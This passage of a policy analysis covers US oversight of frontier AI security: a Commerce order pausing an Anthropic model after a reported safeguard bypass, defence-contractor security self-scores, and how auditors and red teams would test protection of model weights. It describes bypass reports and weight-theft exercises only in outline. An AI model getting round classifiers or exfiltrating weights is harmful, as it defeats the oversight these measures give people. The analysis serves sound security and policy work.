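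The letter of 30 June cited an updated evaluation of the same risk, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). It also relied on three undertakings by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a copy that Reuters saw:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
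- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests) that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard.

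The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the shutdown, which is awkward for the department. Officials could reply that safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still be too weak for a model this capable, but they haven't published how strong the safeguards needed to be.

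### Whether weight security played a part

Nothing public suggests that weight security influenced any of the three letters. The complaint was about what users could get Fable 5 to do, and the fix was a filter on users' requests, which CAISI tested. None of Anthropic's detailed promises mentions protecting weights. The undertaking to address "security risks" and the proposed industry standard are both broad enough to include weight security, but as Spencer Fane notes, nobody has disclosed the specific terms of the undertakings.

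The omission is surprising because theft, which puts the model beyond the developer's safeguards, is the most complete form of diversion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had claimed only that it protected its weights against most non-state attackers. That claim doesn't cover the Chinese and Russian intelligence services that Lutnick's letter was about. An official worried about diversion could have read the report and asked what would stop one of those services from copying Mythos 5.

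The order did not address that danger. Reddie explains that the weights of models like these stay on American servers, and only access to their abilities crosses borders. After 12 June the weights were presumably still on the same servers, with the same defences. Anyone who had already stolen a copy could have kept using it throughout the shutdown.

One part of the order did bear on theft, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the models, and insiders are among the most likely thieves. But nationality is a crude predictor of who might steal, and the order didn't restrict American employees' access. Lutnick also lifted this restriction for Mythos 5 on 26 June, before he restored public access to Fable 5, so he evidently didn't consider it the main protection.

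Anthropic's claims about its own safeguards also had little visible effect. At launch, the company called them the strongest it had ever applied to a model, but warned that making any model impervious to bypasses was probably impossible. A narrow bypass was therefore consistent with what it had published. Commerce acted on an outsider's report, not to punish a false statement as the FTC did with GoDaddy. It then relaxed the restriction after tests by its own researchers and promises about the future.

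### Fast action and a hidden record

Commerce took three days from release to stop a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It could do this largely because the Amazon report was specific. The report described a technique and what the model produced, so anyone with the report and access to the model could repeat the test. A government with only a frontier framework to work from would have struggled to find anything as definite.

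A specific report can still be a poor reason for a restriction if its finding doesn't affect the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the models offline costs $50 million a day and that a serious bypass would allow $1 billion a day in damage. Officials should then shut the models down if the chance that the bypass is serious is above 5%. But if attackers could do 90% of that damage with other companies' models, the shutdown prevents only $100 million a day, and the threshold rises to 50%. Anthropic's comparison with other models was therefore the most important evidence in the dispute. Anthropic made that comparison itself, but other developers and CAISI could repeat it.

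Outsiders had little chance to judge how Commerce weighed any of this. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of both parties asked for the factual basis for the restriction, the technical evaluations and the names of those who prepared them. They also asked whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade Commerce to end the restriction. A published decision explaining Commerce's reasoning would have answered most of these questions.

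Keeping some of the record secret made sense, because a full description of the bypass would have helped attackers until Anthropic blocked it. But that doesn't explain why Commerce gave Anthropic so little in writing, since the company needed the details to fix the fault. It also doesn't explain withholding the details from Congress, whose members had offered to meet in a classified setting.

The June order fits the first section's case for a short restriction based on thin evidence fairly well. It lasted 18 days, officials and the company met almost daily, and the investigation ended in a repair. The main flaw was that nobody outside the Commerce Department knew what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. The letters also left the department free to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its undertakings, and Spencer Fane notes that they set no criteria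 and provide for no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic wrote that officials should have the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The open letter's signatories mostly objected to the judgement in this case, while some European lawmakers objected to the power itself, describing it as a "kill switch" in Washington's hands.

Commerce could try the same approach to weight security. An outside team hired by a developer might report that it had copied the weights of an unreleased model without setting off an alarm. That report would be at least as specific as the Amazon report, and Commerce could more easily argue that there was a risk of diversion to a foreign intelligence service. But a licence requirement wouldn't stop a thief, who would ignore it. It would only give Commerce leverage over the developer, by cutting it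 off from foreign customers until it fixed the problem.

In that negotiation, Commerce could ask for the kind of security conditions set out in the Diffusion Rule. A licence could require the developer to keep the weights on dedicated machines, limit the flow of data, have an accredited assessor check these measures every year, and let BIS inspect. The developer's own security claims would then matter, because it could lose the licence if one were false. This approach would apply the 2025 standards as quickly as Commerce acted in 2026. It would also have the same legal weaknesses as the June letters, particularly if most of the developer's foreign business was remote access.

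### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an order that took a much gentler approach to the same models. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the test's threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

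Lawfare reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after technology leaders objected. Some of them feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

The order's security terms apply to the government's access to models. Developers may share a model "subject to appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" requirements, which are presumably meant to protect the model while officials test it. This is sensible because a testing agency with a copy of the weights would be another place to steal them from. But the order doesn't require developers to show that their own defences are adequate. Its opening section makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section makes this a duty for AI companies.

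The classified test also measures a model's ability to attack other people's systems and doesn't assess how well the developer protects the model itself. The result would be useful for setting a security requirement, because a model that is very good at hacking needs better protection, but the order doesn't set one. An official could learn that a model had crossed the threshold and still not know whether its weights were protected at SL2 or SL4.

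The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a system by this order without relying on an existing statute. Ten days later, Lutnick relied on the 2018 act in his letter to Anthropic. The letter didn't technically contradict the disclaimer, which limits only what that section of the order authorises. But a developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework would reasonably have seen that the same government could impose a licence requirement on 90 minutes' notice.

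### The unpublished framework

The deadline for the framework was 1 August. Two days later an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner's article listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

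The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes a description of covered models as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If that is the definition, it is broader than the order's test of cyber ability and would cover the models whose weights a foreign state would most want. The think tank considers the result a de facto licensing system, because companies that decline to take part know what happened to Anthropic.

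OpenAI's experience gives this view some support. It limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't "quite" what the company thought best. The request likely carried more weight because the official making it had just shut down a competitor's product.

There is no public evidence that the framework covers developers' own security. The order didn't call for that, and the reported definition concerns abilities. But the framework is secret, so it could include questions about weight security without outsiders knowing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's most consequential outputs on trust in institutions alone, without evidence that others can verify. The same objection applies to a secret framework. The public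 can't tell whether, or how strictly, officials check how well developers protect their weights, and people may wrongly assume that they do.

The early-access period would be a good time for the NSA to ask developers about their security. The agency knows more than most about how states steal secrets, and for up to 30 days it could have access to a model whose developer wants approval to proceed. It could ask who can copy the weights, when an outside team last tried to steal them, and what that team managed to take. The framework is voluntary, so a developer could refuse, but it might hesitate because the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers and Commerce has shown that it can turn a model off.

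## Defence contracts and the move from self-scored to assessed security

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has simpler leverage over companies than the Commerce Department because it can refuse to buy from them. Since the end of 2017, it has required contractors that hold its sensitive information to follow a detailed security standard, and since late 2020 it has made them score their own compliance. It came to distrust those scores and planned to start bringing in outside assessors on 10 November 2026, but it suspended the plan four months before that date.

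AI developers have a direct interest in the certification programme that replaces self-scoring, because Congress has told the defence department to write security rules for its AI suppliers and to base them on that programme if it can.

### How a contractor scores itself

The standard is NIST SP 800-171. The version the department enforces has 110 requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret material such as technical drawings. Some are technical, such as a second proof of identity at login, and others concern people and buildings, such as screening staff and escorting visitors. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the same measures.

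A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it hasn't met: five if the gap could lead to serious exploitation of its network or theft of the protected information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if the effect would be limited or indirect. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is −203. A contractor can score below zero with most of the requirements in place. If it missed 23 of the five-point requirements and met all the others, it would score −5 with 79% of the requirements met.

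The total also doesn't show which requirements a company missed. A score of 105 can mean five minor gaps or a single gap that lets an intruder in.

The duty to report a score comes from an interim rule that took effect on 30 November 2020, according to the programme history in the Federal Register (2024). A contractor that handles the protected information must have a recent score on file before the department awards it a contract. Kathuria, Kanu and colleagues (2024) explain that a contractor could comply with a requirement by having a plan to meet it. The rule also set no minimum score, so in principle an honest company could report a poor score and still win work.

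The department also gives each score a confidence grade, which is "low" if the contractor produced the score itself, "medium" if officials have reviewed the contractor's documents, and "high" if they have inspected the controls. These grades are a simple form of assurance level. Officials adopted them at the same time as the scores, so the department never treated a self-score as proof.

### Evidence that the scores ran high

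In 2019, before there were any scores to check, the department's inspector general audited a small group of contractors, not chosen at random, whose contracts already required the standard. The contractors did not follow it consistently. Some lacked multifactor authentication or strong passwords, or had left known weaknesses unrepaired. The audit showed that a signed contract was poor evidence that a company had the controls, but it couldn't show how far companies would overstate a numerical score.

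The best-documented false score came from MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. The company admitted both facts when it settled in March 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

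A contractor that scores 104 has lost only six of the 313 points that can be deducted, but the consultant deducted 252. No requirement is worth more than five points, so the consultant must have judged that MORSECORP fell short on at least 51 of the 110 requirements.

The scores are 18 months apart, and a consultant may mark strictly, particularly one that also sells repairs. These factors might explain some of the 246-point difference, but it is too large for them to explain much of it. The company's other admissions also suggest that its own score was too high. Until February 2023 it had not fully implemented all the controls, including some whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of its network. Until January 2021, the month in which it reported 104, it had no consolidated written plan describing each of its systems and how it protected them. It had also used an outside company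 to host its email without making sure that the host met the required standard.

MORSECORP left its score of 104 on file until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's finding and three months after the government served the company with a subpoena. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) identifies the company's settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to correct its own score after an outsider gave it a lower one. Commissioning an honest assessment therefore carries some legal risk, because the company can no longer claim ignorance of what the assessment finds. Avoiding an assessment in order to stay ignorant isn't safe either, since the law also treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

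That law is the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies the person who sued MORSECORP as Kevin Berich, the company's head of security. His share was $851,000. California's SB 53 protects a security engineer who reports a false claim about model weights, but offers no reward.

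### Why the settlements can't show how common false scores are

The MORSECORP settlement was the ninth under a Justice Department initiative on cybersecurity fraud that began in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). It was the third to focus on NIST SP 800-171, and the largest two settlements were for $11 million each. The nine companies are a tiny fraction of the Defense Department's suppliers and not a random sample. A case is more likely to reach a settlement if the gap is large, if the contracts are worth enough to justify a lawsuit, and if somebody inside the company has the evidence and a reason to use it. The cases therefore show that a self-score can be very inaccurate, but they can't be used to estimate how inaccurate the typical one is.

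A May 2026 survey by Merrill Research covers more companies, with 302 contractors, but it was conducted for CyberSheath, a firm that sells compliance services. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the contractors' average self-score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. The share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

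CyberSheath benefits if contractors doubt themselves, and the survey measured their confidence but didn't check whether their scores were accurate. Still, contractors were most confident when they were reporting their worst scores, and the 2025 average score was the first positive one in the survey's history. A company has little reason to invent a bad score, but good scores became more valuable as outside certification approached, which gave companies reason both to improve their security and to score themselves generously. The survey found that contractors had adopted more security tools, so some of the improvement is probably real. Contractors preparing for an outside assessor may also have read the requirements more closely and found that they had misunderstood some of them.

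Only a comparison of self-scores with outside scores for the same companies could separate these explanations. The suspended plan would have allowed that comparison for a large number of contractors, although many would have fixed their worst gaps before the assessor arrived, hiding part of the earlier error. The department could find out more cheaply by inspecting a random sample. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, says it can step in at any time to assess a contractor in person or through its documents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). If it inspected 50 contractors chosen at random and found that 20 had seriously overstated their scores, the share among all contractors would probably lie between about 26% and 54%. That range is wide, but the nine settlements can't be used to estimate the share at all.

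### What certification was supposed to add

The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check contractors' claims, and issued its final programme rule in October 2024. The programme has three levels.

| Level | What the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses it | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor | Every year |
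| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor for some contracts, an accredited outside assessor for others | Every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information in the most sensitive programmes | The 110, plus 24 aimed at state-backed attackers | Government assessors, after an outside assessor has certified Level 2 | Every three years |

In addition to the assessment, CMMC requires a senior company official to affirm every year that the company still complies. This gives prosecutors a signed statement to compare with the facts.

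At Level 2, a contractor with gaps can receive a conditional status if it scores at least 88, but it can't postpone most of the serious gaps and has to close the rest within 180 days. Under the earlier rule, a plan to close the gaps was enough. A contractor with the average score in the CyberSheath survey would not qualify for conditional status.

The contractor chooses and pays the outside assessors, which are private firms accredited by the Cyber AB, a private non-profit body. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation that works for the government, supported the programme and called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for making sure that contractors meet their contract requirements. Several government bodies had assessed MITRE's own systems.

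The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The second phase would have made outside certification a general condition of winning contracts that involve controlled unclassified information.

### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended CMMC's second phase, kept all the self-assessment duties of the first, and set up a task force to review the whole programme. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes Davies saying that CMMC created "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that outside certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts small businesses'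 compliance costs at more than $7 billion. The head of one small manufacturer told reporters that each year he had to choose between paying for compliance and buying a machine or hiring an engineer.

These estimates are hard to interpret because the contracts already required the 110 measures. If the estimates include the cost of putting the measures in place, they count spending that contractors had already agreed to and that assessment would only have helped to enforce. The assessor's fee and the extra documents are new costs. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* says that businesses' difficulty in meeting the existing standards probably helped to motivate the halt. If so, the cost objection is evidence that many contractors were less secure than their contracts required.

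Contractors in the CyberSheath survey spent an average of $155,204 a year on compliance, and 77% thought their budget was right or more than enough. But most were prime contractors, which deal with the department directly and may be larger than the firms officials were worried about.

Even contractors that could afford an assessment faced a shortage of assessors. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were around 100 in May, when experts thought the programme needed thousands. If each of 100 assessors completed 25 assessments a year, they could issue 2,500 certificates a year. Since a certificate lasts three years, they could keep only 7,500 contractors certified at a time.

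Davies also objects to what certification measures. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She wants continuous checks instead of an assessment on a single day, and she complained that CMMC didn't mention the machinery on factory floors. Her criticism is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to the remaining self-assessments, because they also describe a single day and cover the same 110 requirements, and no outsider checks them.

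The programme's defenders want to keep the outside check and cut the paperwork around it. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the system's survival, supports removing duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard at all (*CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, 2026). In a survey for CyberSheath, 90% of contractors favoured a legal minimum for security and 74% wanted it to be easier to implement.

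The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said that over half favoured the pause. That figure deserves some caution because the SBA Office of Advocacy told small businesses that the task force would use the answers to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens", which invited them to describe burdens. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

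In the meantime, enforcement depends more than before on the accuracy of self-assessments, according to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*. Officials can still inspect selected contractors, and prosecutors can still use the False Claims Act. Both are more useful for pursuing contractors already under suspicion than for finding inaccurate self-assessments that nobody suspects.

### Section 1513 and the AI suppliers

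Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 on the assumption that it could build on CMMC. Section 1513, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the secretary of defense to develop a cybersecurity and physical security framework for AI that the department acquires, and to require suppliers to follow it by amending the department's contracting rules or taking similar action. Ferraro calls this an important first in *CMMC for AI*, a law firm's commentary.

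*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) covers any company, including cloud providers, that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Defense Department under a contract or other agreement. Its security framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. It must also include continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

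The definition of what suppliers have to protect is unusually wide. It includes model weights, source code, training data, and details of the methods and algorithms behind the system. By comparison, California's SB 53 covers only unreleased weights, and RAND needed a second set of levels to cover methods. The definition also covers everything involved in the "development and deployment lifecycle" of a system that the department acquires. If a developer sells the department a special version of a model that it also sells to the public, the underlying model's weights and training methods could count as components. The department might then have a say in how the developer protects its main commercial asset. The developer could respond that, under another clause, the department must tailor its requirements narrowly.

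Section 1513 also addresses which models need which protection, a question RAND's scale leaves open. Security must be proportional to the danger posed by theft of the technology or tampering with it. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence, military command and classified work. That is far more demanding than the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. A developer could hardly claim to meet the strictest requirements while saying, as Anthropic does, that it can't stop states that use novel attacks.

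But the section doesn't specify who would check compliance. It tells the department to extend its existing security frameworks, including CMMC, as far as feasible, but the department has suspended CMMC's outside assessments. If the reformed programme relies on self-assessment, the rules for AI suppliers may too. The section also requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives suppliers a credible argument against almost any expensive control.

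Progress is difficult to follow because the act set no deadline for the framework and doesn't require the department to publish the status update due to the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026. No public version of the framework or new contract clause appears to have followed. A companion section, 1512, covers the department's own AI security policy and required a report by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. In October, Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported on a Senate proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

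### From contractors to AI developers

The scoring system shows that a government can require security claims specific enough to be proven false. MORSECORP couldn't defend its score of 104 by arguing about what "aligned" meant, because the method fixed the number of points deducted for each gap. Officials could similarly ask an AI developer to list exactly which measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark it lacks.

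The False Claims Act would also apply to a developer that sells to the department and misstates its security to get paid. A head of security with evidence could then expect a share of the proceeds, which makes detection more likely than under the state AI laws. However, a false sentence in a frontier framework would not be enough by itself, because the government would have to connect it to a claim for payment.

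The strongest objection to CMMC, its cost to small firms, hardly applies to frontier developers. The $593,800 that might ruin a machine shop is about 0.12% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the state laws' main duties apply. Frontier developers would also need only a small number of assessors, rather than thousands. Those assessors would have to understand both AI systems and state-backed attackers, and may be harder to find than ordinary ones. With so few developers, the government could examine every one instead of estimating error rates from a sample.

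NIST SP 800-171 is a poor fit for AI developers. It protects documents on ordinary business networks, and a developer with a perfect score could still have its model weights stolen by a capable state. A three-year certificate also suits a machine shop better than a company that adds computing sites and trains new models every few months. The yearly affirmation would help only if the company reassessed its systems before signing.

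The greatest difference is in what happens when a company fails or refuses. A contractor that makes parts for fighter aircraft may have no other customer, so losing a contract can put it out of business. A frontier developer sells mostly to businesses and the public. Suppose a defence contract would earn a developer $30 million, but the required security would cost $100 million. The developer would do better to decline, unless the security was worth at least $70 million to it for other reasons. The department would then lose a supplier, and the weights would be no better protected.

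These rules don't apply to a developer that never sells to the department, however dangerous its models. The government can also exclude a company from them by refusing to buy from it, as it did when it blacklisted Anthropic, because there is then no contract in which to write a security requirement.

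## What an independent assessment would have to establish

A Defense Department assessor checks a contractor against a fixed list of 110 requirements. Anyone assessing how well a frontier developer protects its weights would first have to decide what to check. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, found no security standard made specifically for AI data centres. The assessor would also need access to machines, logs and staff that outsiders rarely see, and would have to find out whether an attacker could get past the controls. One proposal from 2026 describes how such an audit might work, and another turns RAND's highest security level into written requirements.

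### Auditing from non-public evidence

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. A developer that accurately describes weak security would pass the check on its claims but fail the check on its practices. California's law penalises only false claims and broken promises, so an audit for California could check claims alone, while an audit for a licence would also have to evaluate practices.

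Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company. A developer keeps many versions of its models, including training snapshots, internal research versions, previews for partners and copies in customers' data centres. An auditor who examines only the best-known product may be right about that product and still mislead people about the company.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). The levels measure the auditor's confidence, not the developer's security, so an auditor could be highly confident that a developer's defences are very poor. The proposal describes the levels largely in terms of testing models. For the security of weights, they would mean roughly the following:

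| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude about weights | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, company statements, a few interviews | The company's documents have no glaring conflict with its claims | The controls may exist only on paper |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, incident history, interviews across teams | The controls worked in the places the auditor sampled | Unsampled systems, or deliberate concealment |
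| AAL-3, high | Years; the right to examine anything, with continuous monitoring | The controls work across the company, and the auditor would notice a major change | Very sophisticated deception, or compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections by several independent teams | The claim holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

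AAL-1 is of little use for weights, because an auditor can't learn how a company stores them by querying the model. AAL-2 is the lowest level worth having for a licence, because the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, expected it to become practical by mid-2026, and guessed that it would cost $1 million or more.

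Brundage and colleagues don't consider the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, feasible yet. An AAL-3 auditor would have to account for the developer's computing power well enough to rule out a large undeclared training run. This matters for security too, because assessors wouldn't know to look for the weights from such a run. An AAL-4 auditor would also need hardware that can prove what it has run, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. The tools are immature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small models outside production. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI and would gain from more auditing, but that gives them no reason to understate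 what audits can do.

### What the SL5 Standard writes down

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) shows what it takes to turn a RAND level into requirements that someone could inspect. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, dated March 2026 and posted as a paper in May. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that the Diffusion Rule also used. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the Standard fills some of them and adds guidance.

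One NIST control restricts who may enter a facility without an escort but lets the organisation decide what qualifies someone. The Standard requires the highest of its five staff clearances and at least two authorised people present at all times. An inspector could prove a breach with a single door log. Another control requires two people to authorise certain actions. The Standard mostly lets the developer decide which actions these are, though it emphasises operations on protected models.

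The design centres on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where systems can use the weights directly. Only tested and signed code may run there, nobody may write code interactively, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop a theft even if every other measure fails. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and staff must carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might rule out training a model across several sites and list it as an open question.

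The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions. It counts misaligned AI models as insider threats but has no measures specific to them yet. It requires developers to screen incoming data for hidden attacks, though it acknowledges that nobody can do this reliably against a sophisticated adversary. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government.

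For a regulator, the most important omission from the SL5 Standard is an outside assessor. The developer decides which of its models need SL5, and its own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. Unless that rule changes, a developer's claim to meet the standard would still be a self-assessment, although against much better criteria.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL5 would take at least five years with active government support, compared with about one year for SL3 and two to three for SL4. Some of the same people contributed to both documents, so the timelines probably differ because the first is a target and the second is a forecast.

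SL3 is the more pressing case for a licence, and a written standard for it may be coming. NIST (2026) listed a RAND researcher's talk, "RAND SL3 Standard", on the agenda of a July workshop. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST study published the same month, covers threats and security gaps in AI data centres. Until there is a finished standard, an assessor would have to work from RAND's 2024 benchmark.

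### One SL3 claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer, Company C, applies for a licence that requires SL3. On 1 March it writes, "Every copy of our best model's weights is protected at SL3." The regulator sends an assessor.

The assessor begins by asking what the sentence means, because a reference to RAND can mean different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's goals and principles but expressly not to its benchmarks. That leaves an assessor with no list to test. Company C agrees in writing that its sentence means both that the listed measures are in place and that an OC3 attacker (a crime syndicate or an insider) would probably fail.

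An independent assessment would have to establish where every copy of the model's weights is held. Company C's register lists six places: a training cluster, a research cluster, a backup store, two cloud providers and one customer's data centre. The assessor compares the register with cloud bills, records of computing use and logs of large transfers, and finds a seventh place, a firm that tested the model before launch and still has a slightly earlier version. That version would be nearly as valuable to a thief.

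The assessor has to treat the cloud providers separately, because their administrators may be able to access the weights and the assessor has no contract with them. Company C's contracts allow it to send an inspector to both providers. The customer refuses to admit anyone and offers a general security certificate. The assessor records the customer's site as "not examined", because the certificate doesn't show who can copy these weights.

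The assessor matches each SL3 measure to a policy or design document, and asks for past test reports, incident records and a list of exceptions. According to these documents, 18 people can copy the weights, which is within RAND's limit of 20, and two people must approve every change to sensitive code.

The assessor then checks the configuration evidence by watching an engineer export the live permissions. The export shows the 18 people with access, plus nine administrators who can grant themselves access, for a total of 27. The approval logs contain 12,000 changes. In a random sample of 200, every change has two approvals, but up to 1.5% of all changes, or 180, could still lack them. A search of the whole log finds 31 changes with only one approval. The sample had about a 60% chance of missing all 31, so an assessor should search complete records wherever software can do it.

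In an interview without managers in the room, an engineer on the night shift explains the 31 changes. When something breaks at 3 a.m. and the second approver is asleep, staff use an emergency override that isn't in any document. Company C puts a second approver on call, cuts the number of people who can copy the weights to 19, and has the testing firm delete its copy under supervision.

The attackers in the red-team exercise should match the class named in the claim, so the assessor hires ten professionals for four months with a budget of $1 million. Some start from outside, and others have an ordinary employee's credentials. They try to steal a dummy file as large as the model weights and stored beside them, so nobody has to move the real weights. Gekker and colleagues want written specifications for such exercises because companies often give the team too few resources or forbid realistic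 tactics. The rules for this exercise allow deception, malicious software and attempts to enter buildings, and only a few executives know the dates. The team can't bribe or threaten anyone, so the borrowed credentials stand in for an employee who has agreed to help.

In the ninth week, the team copies the dummy file from one of the cloud providers, where the alarm threshold for unusual transfers was set too high. Gekker and colleagues suggest two weeks as a possible deadline for fixing urgent weaknesses. Company C meets that deadline, and nobody gets the file in a second exercise of the same size.

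At the end of the year, the assessor reports that five sites holding the weights have all the SL3 measures, that it did not examine a sixth, and that one exercise succeeded before the repair and one failed after it. Company C's claim of 1 March was false in several respects, though the company probably believed it. The regulator could license the five sites and require Company C either to remove the weights from the customer's data centre or to arrange for an inspector to examine it.

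*Events that void the result.* Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a material change undermines them, but acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what counts as material. The licence should therefore list the events. For Company C, they could be:

- a new site or cloud provider that holds the weights
- more than 20 people able to copy them
- a new way of storing or serving the model
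- an intrusion, or evidence of a disloyal employee
- a newly discovered attack that defeats a control the finding relies on
- a missed deadline for a repair

A new model should void the result even if Company C's defences stay the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the threat grows as models become more capable, so protection that was enough for last year's model may be too weak for this year's. The result should also expire after six months or a year, because some changes will go unnoticed.

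### How much a failed attack proves

If n attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate consistent with n failures and no successes is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value of p that makes this chance 5%.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Success rate still possible at 95% confidence | Cost at $1 million each |
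| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | $1 million |
| 5 | 45% | $5 million |
| 14 | 19% | $14 million |
| 30 | about 10% | $30 million |
| 59 | about 5% | $59 million |

Company C's one exercise after the repair, in which the attacker failed, provides almost no statistical support for its claim. If RAND's "likely" means that the attacker fails more often than not, it would take at least five failed attempts in a row to establish that at 95% confidence, because four would still be consistent with a success rate of 53%. Most of the support has to come from the permissions, logs and repairs.

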